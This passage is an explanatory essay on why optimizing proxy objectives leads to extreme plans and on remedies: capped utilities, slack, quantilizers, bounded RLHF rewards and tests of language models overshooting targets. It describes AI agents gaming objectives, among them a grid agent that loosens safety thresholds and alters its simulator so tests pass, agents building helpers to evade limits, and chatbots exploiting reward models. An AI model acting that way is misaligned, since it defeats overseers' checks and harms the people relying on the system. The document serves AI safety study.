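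The main example is the sorcerer's apprentice, in which someone asks an agent to fill a cauldron. If utility rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets are better than four, and the agent floods the room. If the designer then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, it can stay within that limit and build other agents that flood the room.

The designer might instead assign a utility of 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to anything else. Pouring in four buckets of water leaves it full with probability 99.9%, since something might tip it over or remove the water. Building helpers that keep refilling it raises the probability to 99.99%. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so an agent maximizing it still prefers the second plan, even though utility is capped at 1.

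A last attempt is to build an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Flooding the room also meets this threshold. Which plan the agent adopts then depends on how it searches. Yudkowsky notes that the search could favour the flood if even one stage ranks plans by something else, such as the disk space they need. The agent might also meet its threshold by building another agent that maximizes without restraint.

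Only some of these steps follow from the mathematics:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A maximizer prefers a 99.99% chance of success to 99.9% | follows, if the utility counts no other difference between the plans |
| A threshold of 0.999 admits both plans | follows |
| Extreme measures raise the chance of success | depends on the facts, since helpers can also fail or get in the way |
| The agent finds the extreme plan and chooses it | depends on its abilities and its search method |
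| Most objectives people could specify have an extreme best plan | conjecture |
| Most simple patches fail | conjecture, supported by examples |

Yudkowsky calls the problem hypothesized. He claims that it is important and that most simple patches fail to fix it, but not that it is unsolvable. The argument also depends on human values being complex. If they were simple enough to specify in full, the highest-scoring plan would be the one people wanted.

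The cauldron example is less robust than it looks. The extreme plan gains only 0.0009 in expected utility, so a penalty of 0.0000003 per bucket would make four buckets better than 4,000. But this penalty only discourages using more water. Locking everyone out of the room might also raise the chance that the cauldron stays full, without using any extra buckets. That plan would satisfy a specification that limits the water on the floor, with plenty of slack.

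Testing may not reveal the problem in time, because a weak agent may have only ordinary ways to fill a cauldron or make people smile. It then behaves as intended until it gains abilities that make extreme ways possible.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the concern about omitted variables as a theorem. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a human values, and the human's utility U rises continuously with each of them. The attributes compete for resources, so a state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C rises continuously with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The human can describe only some of the attributes, so an agent maximizes a proxy that rises with those and leaves out the rest.

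The paper's first result is that if the agent's changes to the world settle into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an included one, and raise the proxy further. This makes Russell's claim exact when all the attributes compete for the same resources.

An omitted attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, so the second result gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact (here, closed and bounded) set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (The attributes' lowest values don't count as limits here.) If the condition holds, then for any proxy and any level u, the agent eventually brings utility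 below u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof considers the set of feasible states worth at least u. Let s* be a state in this set with the highest proxy score. From s*, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an included one. If the omitted attribute can go that low, the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than s*. The highest proxy scores are therefore all outside the set, so an agent that approaches them ends up at states worth less than u.

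Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a simple example. The attributes are happiness x and beauty z, their sum is the true utility, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, the result depends on how low z can go:

| Lowest possible z | Final x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
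| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The loss grows because giving up more z adds almost nothing to x. If the limit were x + z ≤ 10 instead, each unit taken from z would add a full unit to x, and the utility would stay at 10. The feasible states with utility of at least u would then form an unbounded strip, so the condition would fail.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. For every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy, utility rose at first and later fell below its starting level. But the loss is limited here because a negative value counts as much toward the limit of 100 as a positive one, so the omitted attributes stop at zero. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, utility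 ends at about 14.1 out of a possible 20.

### The remedies its authors propose

The first remedy is to hold every omitted attribute at its current value. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in utility. In Neth's example, an agent that starts at (3,3) and may not change z raises x to 3.58, which gives a utility of 6.58, nearly the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

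The second remedy is for the human to check the state at regular intervals and then change the proxy or switch the agent off. This guarantees nothing if the agent may waste resources, because before the first check the agent could destroy a great deal of an attribute omitted from the proxy for a tiny gain in an included one. The analysis therefore assumes that the agent wastes nothing. The human then includes in the proxy the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resource. Utility is certain to rise for a while, as long as the agent changes the world slowly relative to how often the human checks and doesn't interfere with the checks.

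Neither remedy alone is sure to reach the best state, but combining them provably does if U is concave and C is convex. At each check, the proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest return per unit of resource, and the agent holds the others constant.

Neth objects that this combination requires the human to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. A weaker version is to stop the agent whenever things seem to be getting worse. People would then need only to sense the direction of change, but the agent would have to let them switch it off.

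### Objections to the theorem

NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but the meta-review recorded concerns about how far the paper's results apply to real systems and how transparent their conditions are.

Neth raises two more specific objections. First, the lowest possible values may prevent the harm. If z can't fall below 0 and the agent starts at (2,2), utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimizing the proxy beats doing nothing. Second, the compactness condition excludes any utility with a worst possible value. An S-shaped function of x + z ranks all states in the same order as x + z and leads to the same mistake, but it fails the condition.

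Neth proposes a replacement condition that is easier to check. Suppose some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Then, by the first theorem, an agent that settles at the proxy's optimum leaves the world worse than it found it. The condition holds for a start at (3,3), where utility is 6, but not for a start at (2,2). It seems plausible for much of what people value, since the present world contains at least some of most things that matter. Like the original theorem, the result describes only the final state, not how soon the harm begins.

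### Listing more variables

The obvious fix is to include the missing variables, which works for any harm that someone has identified. For example, a limit of w ≤ 4 would leave two thirds of the stream's water in place but lengthen the start-up from 6 minutes to 22. Applied fully, this fix would require, in Yudkowsky's terms, an agent whose objective covers everything people care about.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe an agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers can patch any single failure of this kind once they know of it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

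Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain. Suppose that safe performance means at least 0.5 on their scale, that their benchmark for optimizing an unrelated objective is 0.01, and that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome with an average probability of at most one in a billion. The objective must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. They have much larger amounts in mind, with terabytes of data for each of perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension lets similar outcomes share a value, but people generalize much more widely, so the bound may greatly overstate the difficulty.

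An objective that includes everything people value can still lead to an extreme plan if it weighs those things wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxy objectives that increase with every attribute people value but trade those attributes off at different rates than people would. In their example, a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

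Such a proxy always leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind leads to the worst of these states. For the two machines, these states are the points on the sloping edge, where the true earnings, 3x + 2y, range from 22 to 27, so a proxy with the wrong weights can reduce them by at most 5. If the specification covers every attribute that matters, a verifier can limit the damage from wrong weights by certifying only acceptable states.

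They also show that even an interior optimum can be the worst choice available. A proxy may match the true values to within any tolerance on all but a tiny share of states and still have a narrow spike at the state where the true value is lowest. If that state is in the interior, so is the proxy's optimum. They show only that such proxies exist, and they consider their construction unnatural, so the result does not estimate how often training would produce one.

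Including a variable in the proxy reward can even cause harm. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, one that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The policy that maximizes this proxy stays at the instrumental goal, because going on to the real goal would mean spending a long time in a state with little reward.

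### Stricter specifications

A conservative specification can worsen the variables it leaves out. Suppose a plant has to dispose of 8 units of waste, and the specification lets it put at most 5 into a river. The other 3 go into the ground, which the specification doesn't mention. Tightening the river's limit to 3 sends 5 units into the ground, yet the plan looks safer if judged only by the specification.

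Another kind of conservative specification limits change in everything in the world model, whether or not anyone has named it as a possible harm. If no modelled variable may move more than 5% from its normal value without explicit permission, the controller can draw at most 0.6 units from the stream, and the start-up takes 28.8 minutes. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, and it seems the most useful of the replies for a verified system because it doesn't require a list of harms. It doesn't limit changes to anything the model omits. Someone must also decide which changes to permit, because a useful system has to change something and some harms come from failing to act while conditions get worse.

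### Shorter plans and fewer resources

Bounding a plan's duration and resources limits how far it can push any variable, including unlisted ones. If the controller can draw at most 1 unit of water per day from the stream and its authority lasts three days, it can take no more than 3 units. People can then review the result before renewing the plan.

Marklund and colleagues offer some theoretical support for limiting what an agent can do. They prove, under a mild condition, that however little information about preferences the designer provides, some proxy combined with the right restraint on optimization performs better than the best uninformed policy. The proof doesn't show how to find the right amount of restraint for a real system.

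A short horizon also leaves out the state of the world when the plan ends. A controller that optimizes only for the next 30 days gains nothing by leaving the machines in working order on day 31. As the 50-kilogram rule showed, a resource limit restricts only what it counts, so an agent can get around it by building helpers whose work isn't counted. Some harms also take very little time or material. A verifier would have to bound the plan's lasting effects as well as its duration, which requires a world model that includes those effects.

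## What objective should an optimizer confined to a verified set be given?

A designer who can't list every harm still chooses the objective, which determines how much slack a plan leaves in the limits the verifier checks. A controller that maximizes 3x + 2y leaves no slack in two of those limits. The designer could instead give it a target, cap its score, penalize effort, or have it sample from good settings, though each of these gives up some performance.

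### The price of slack

Suppose the controller maximizes min(3x + 2y, K) and an explicit rule breaks the ties: among the settings that reach the cap, it takes the one whose smallest slack is largest. If a setting has a slack of at least s in both x ≤ 7 and x + y ≤ 10, then

3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x ≤ 2(10 − s) + (7 − s) = 27 − 3s.

A setting that earns K can therefore have a slack of at most (27 − K)/3 in both limits at once, and the setting (7 − s, 3) achieves this with s = (27 − K)/3. With K = 24 the controller chooses (6,3), which has a slack of 1 in each limit. With K = 18 it chooses (4,3), which has a slack of 3 in each. Each unit of slack in both limits lowers earnings by 3, the sum of the multipliers (2 for the pipe and 1 for the first machine). Slack in y ≤ 8 does not lower earnings, because that limit has a multiplier of zero.

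Using the same slack for every limit sacrifices more of the objective than necessary if some limits are more certain than others. If the pipe's limit could be wrong by 0.5 and the first machine's by only 0.1, matching each slack to its error worsens the objective by 2·0.5 + 1·0.1 = 1.1. A slack of 0.5 in both would worsen it by 1.5.

In concave problems with convex limits, the multipliers give a lower bound on the loss from keeping a margin. For example, the ten most congested transmission limits in Texas had congestion rents of about $1.06 billion in a year, so as a rough estimate, keeping 1% of each limit in reserve would have cost at least $10.6 million.

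Near an interior peak, adding a little slack barely lowers the objective. With the objective −(x − 4)² − (y − 3)², moving a distance d from the peak lowers the objective by d². Raising the pipe's slack from 3 to 3.1 requires a move of about 0.07, which lowers the objective by 0.005. Halving such a move quarters the loss, whereas at the corner (7,3) halving the slack only halves the loss.

Leaving slack also worsens the objective less when the objective includes real drawbacks such as wear. With wear of 0.2(x² + y²), the best setting is still on the pipe's limit, but the first unit of slack in that limit worsens the objective by 0.6 instead of 2.

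### Fixing the score or fixing the slack

The controller would also choose (6,3) if it maximized 3x + 2y after the designer had tightened every upper limit by 1. The cap fixes the earnings and lets the slack vary, while the margin fixes the slack and lets the earnings vary. The difference shows when conditions change. Suppose the pipe loses capacity and the verifier lowers its limit:

| Pipe's limit | Cap of 24, largest slack | Margin of 1 | Target of (4,3) |
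|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | earns 24, slack 1 | earns 24, slack 1 | earns 18, slack 3 |
| 9 | earns 24, slack 0.33 | earns 22, slack 1 | earns 18, slack 2 |
| 8 | earns 23, slack 0 | earns 20, slack 1 | earns 18, slack 1 |
| 6 | earns 18, slack 0 | earns 15, slack 1 | earns 15.5, slack 0 |

(Slack here means the smallest slack in the three upper limits.)

The capped controller loses its slack before its earnings fall. Once it can no longer reach the cap, it acts as an ordinary maximizer again, and the operator is unlikely to notice from its earnings, since 23 is close to 24. The controller with a margin earns less but keeps its slack. A margin is therefore safer when the designer knows which limits are uncertain and by roughly how much. Setting the cap 3 below the most the controller could currently earn would restore the slack, but this is equivalent to using a margin.

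The target works well until it becomes infeasible. The controller then moves to the nearest feasible setting, which is on the pipe's limit. Using the target also sacrifices a third of the possible earnings in normal conditions.

Charging for effort controls slack less directly. In the earlier example, each machine's benefit levels off separately and each unit of output costs c:

2 − exp(−0.3x) − exp(−0.2y) − c(x + y).

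At c = 0.1 the best setting is about (3.66, 3.47), which leaves a slack of 2.9 in the pipe's limit. At c = 0.08 the slack is 1.0, and below about 0.071 it is zero, so reducing c by less than a third removes all the slack. If c is a real cost, such as energy, it makes sense to run the machines harder when c falls, but the designer can't rely on the slack. If c is an artificial penalty, the designer has to recalibrate it whenever the benefits change.

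### Specifications that the system can fully satisfy

Dalrymple and colleagues apply boundedness to the safety specification for a related purpose. They rule out specifications that evaluate the state of the world on an unbounded scale, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, and being able to do so relieves optimization pressure.

If the specification asked for the lowest possible pressure in the pipe, every reduction would count as an improvement, so the controller would switch off both machines, and a more capable one would look for ways to empty the pipe. A specification that only requires the pressure to stay below the pipe's rating is satisfied at (3,4), and the controller gains nothing by reducing it further. Similarly, an agent told to minimize the probability of harm always has more to do, unless it only has to keep that probability below a threshold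 such as 0.1%.

Boundedness is only a minimum condition for the objective. Dalrymple and colleagues justify it by noting that complete satisfaction must at least be conceivable. A score such as 1 − exp(−x) is bounded, but no x reaches its ceiling, so the optimizer can always score higher by increasing x. A useful specification needs a passing level that the system can reach.

This requirement doesn't shape a separate reward that the system maximizes among the policies that pass. At (7,3) the controller fully satisfies the pressure specification but still sits at two limits, because it is maximizing 3x + 2y. To stop the objective from pushing it there, the designer must also turn performance into a requirement that can be met, such as earnings of at least 24.

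The designer can then reverse the roles and minimize harm subject to a minimum level of performance. In the earlier example with two plans, the agent earned 6.8 on average with a 1% chance of harm. If it instead minimizes harm while averaging at least 6.4, it uses the fast plan 10% of the time, and the chance of harm falls to 0.5%. This optimum is also on a boundary, but the active limit is now the one on performance, so an error in that limit reduces earnings rather than bursting a pipe.

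The drawback of the reversal is that the agent now optimizes against the verifier's estimate of harm. By the optimizer's curse, the policy with the lowest estimated harm among thousands is likely to be one whose harm the verifier has underestimated. The tie-breaking rule for the cap has the same weakness, since it selects the setting with the most estimated slack.

A designer can reduce this pressure by requiring enough slack instead of maximizing it. Requiring earnings of at least 22 and a slack of at least 1 in each upper limit leaves a triangle with corners at (6,3), (6,2) and (4,5). The controller could pick a point in this triangle at random.

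### Sampling from good options

In 2016, Jessica Taylor developed the idea of random choice into a general rule called quantilization. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution γ over actions, such as the actions people would normally take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and samples from that part in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it samples from γ itself, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer.

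The rule's safety guarantee follows from the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If p(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a, then p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, so for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

If the base distribution leads to catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. The same hundredfold limit on the increase applies to every kind of harm, including harms nobody has written down, so it covers omitted variables in a way that slack can't.

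Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. This is because a quantilizer solves a linear program. It maximizes Σ p(a)u(a), where u(a) is an action's expected utility, subject to 0 ≤ p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q and Σ p(a) = 1. The solution gives the best actions as much probability as the limits allow and the rest none. So a quantilizer is itself an optimum at a corner of the feasible set, but the upper limits on its probabilities come from the base distribution.

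To compare this with a margin, suppose that the base distribution is uniform over the five-sided figure and that the pipe really takes only 9.5 units:

| Rule | Average earnings | Chance of exceeding 9.5 | Quantilizer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 15.6 | 6% | – |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 20.4 | 12% | at most 12% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 24.2 | 42% | at most 60% |
| Maximizer | 27 | 100% | none |
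| Maximizer with a margin of 0.5 | 25.5 | 0% | none |

The margin works far better against an error that the designer anticipated, because it earns more than either quantilizer and never exceeds the true limit. The case for quantilizers rests on harms that no limit covers, and how well they protect against those harms depends on the base distribution. If people's usual plans drain the stream one time in ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may drain it every time without violating its guarantee. There is also no particular reason to expect a uniform distribution over a verified set to be harmless.

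Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If an agent samples three successive actions separately, each from the best tenth, a harm that requires a particular combination of all three can become 1,000 times as likely. Sampling whole plans limits the factor to 10, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Developers of chatbots face a similar choice of objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise the reward model's scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that even a nearly perfect reward model's scores only correlate with the chatbot's real performance. Overoptimizing these scores has produced chatbots that write long, confident answers that aren't more helpful,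 or that repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the scores.

Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 that training should raise the reward only up to a measured threshold. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method with a reward model based on a language model. To find the threshold, the researchers first train chatbots without restraint and compare the proxy's scores with those of a more trusted "gold" model. They repeat this several times and use the most cautious threshold. The final training run keeps the chatbot as close as possible to the original model while reaching that score. The method therefore caps the reward and explicitly breaks ties by closeness to the original model instead of by slack.

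Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounded rewards more broadly. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 examples with PPO. Capping the reward alone helped, and lower caps helped more. Their preferred method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts a reference answer's score from the score of the chatbot's answer and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The reward therefore rises fastest at the start of training and then levels off.

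After one pass through the data, another language model compared each trained chatbot's answers with those of the starting model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement, and the figures correct for the length of the answers:

| Reward used in training | Bounded | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | no | 0.1% |
| Score standardized by its running mean and spread | no | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | yes, but the bounds move | 0.0% |
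| Logarithm of an S-shaped curve | above only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | yes | 67.0% |
| PAR | yes | 70.8% |

The raw score kept rising in training while the answers became almost worthless. But a bound alone wasn't enough. Clipping did no better than the raw score, likely because the clipping window moved up with the chatbot's scores, so there was always more to gain.

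A saturating reward doesn't move the optimum by itself. It needs an opposing term, which in these experiments was a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.005, for departing from the starting model. At an exact optimum, a gain of r in reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^(r/0.005). If one answer beats the reference by 7 points and another beats it by 20, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, the extra 13 points of raw score multiply the second answer's odds by e^2600. With PAR, the extra reward is only about 0.0009, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. Past a certain score, exploiting the reward model further adds almost nothing to the chatbot's reward.

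Fu and colleagues put more weight on a different explanation, that bounding the reward helps PPO's critic, a second network trained to predict future rewards. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unreliable, and a bound limits how much the total reward can vary. In their tests, PAR helped less with GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, which supports this explanation. The strong result from rescaling also fits, since rescaled rewards stay small but have no plateau. So the table isn't clean evidence that chatbots need a reward they can satisfy.

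The benefit also varied between models. On a second dataset, training on the raw score collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. PAR had a limited effect on the win rate of the best version saved during training. It mainly kept the chatbot good for longer, so the timing of early stopping mattered less. Two of the paper's authors checked 200 comparisons from PAR training by hand and found win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. These results all come from dialogue, where the reward was a flawed proxy and the chatbot faced no safety limits.

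### Whether language models hold a target

A bounded objective is useful only if the system acts on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on controlling simple quantities through text, with ten runs per task. In each run, the model chose how much to consume at each of 100 steps, while small random changes pushed the quantity up or down. The reward was highest near a target of 100 and fell on both sides.

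Both models mostly stayed close to a single target, but with two independent targets they often let one quantity run far past its target after a period of good control. In the worst published run, GPT-4o mini began well, then consumed more at almost every step, up to 325 units at a time, and ended 10,978 above the target. The models couldn't consume negative amounts, so only random changes could lower the quantity. In the published part of that run, these never lowered it by more than 7 per step, and even at that rate recovery would have taken more than 1,500 steps. Two other published runs ended 227 and 131 above the target.

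It is harder to say how often this happened, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published no overall rates and picked the runs in their tables to show failures. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, gives only an overall result for each task, reporting that both models generally succeeded with one target and failed with two. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a summary by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they started to run away.

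In another task, which had no targets, the models divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, so the best plan was to keep the totals roughly equal, as with ln x + ln y. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku balanced the goals for a few steps and then gave everything to one of them, which ended at 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. That would be reasonable if the objective were linear. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training on linear sums of rewards may have taught the models to favour such corner solutions, though they don't test this. Telling the models explicitly that balance would score higher improved the results but didn't prevent every failure.

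The instruction to optimize for the best rewards may have contributed. But the single-target task used the same wording, and the models handled it.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes earlier tests of agents on a small grid with food. When the goal was to eat as much as possible, GPT-4o mini scored 19.95, about the same as hand-written rules (19.90). When the agent had to avoid both hunger and overeating, the rules scored 8.20 and GPT-4o mini scored −92.75, slightly worse than random moves. Standard reinforcement learning agents also scored between about −91 and −92 on new layouts. The score combines penalties for eating too little and too much, so it doesn't show which mistake the agents made. The language model also had only one test episode.

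GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are small models from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. But they show that writing a target into the reward isn't enough, and that a test has to run for many steps and include several targets at once. A fixed control rule or a monitor that stops consumption above a set level would have prevented the runaway cases, because the correct action in those cases was to do nothing.

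### When slack is worth its price

When a verified set has explicit limits, software can compute a safe target, which answers the objection that targets and caps require the designer to know one already. The setting that makes the smallest of the five slacks as large as possible is about (3.33, 3.33), where that smallest slack is 3.33. The designer still has to decide how to compare slacks in quantities with different units, such as pressure and temperature. One reasonable way is to divide each slack by the likely error in its limit.

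The objection is stronger for language models, because nobody can write their limits as a few inequalities. Moskovitz and colleagues find the threshold by training past it and watching the results get worse, which is acceptable for a chatbot in a laboratory but not for an agent that could cause serious harm by overshooting.

Useful work also often takes place at a limit, as in Skogestad's gas plant. Slack there adds no safety if the limit is sound and the specification complete. If the limit is only an estimate, the right amount depends on how much a violation costs. Suppose the error in the pipe's limit is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, slack costs 2 per unit, and a burst costs L. The controller should then choose the slack s that minimizes

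2s + L·P(error > s).

The best slack is zero for L = 1, about 0.43 for L = 10, and about 0.61 for L = 100, where the chance of a burst is 0.12%. Raising L from 10 to 100 makes a burst ten times as bad but justifies only 0.18 more units of slack, because large errors are rare under a normal distribution. The increase would be larger with fatter tails.

A cap can also discard value. If 3x + 2y measured litres of drinking water for a town, a cap of 18 would withhold a third of what the pumps could safely deliver. A cap suits goals that people can satisfy, like a comfortable room temperature. For goals where more is always better, a margin is better because it lets performance rise with capacity. If engineers replaced the pipe with one that takes 12 units, the controller with a margin of 1 would raise its earnings from 24 to 28. The controller with a cap of 24 would still earn 24, and its slack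 would rise from 1 to 2.33.
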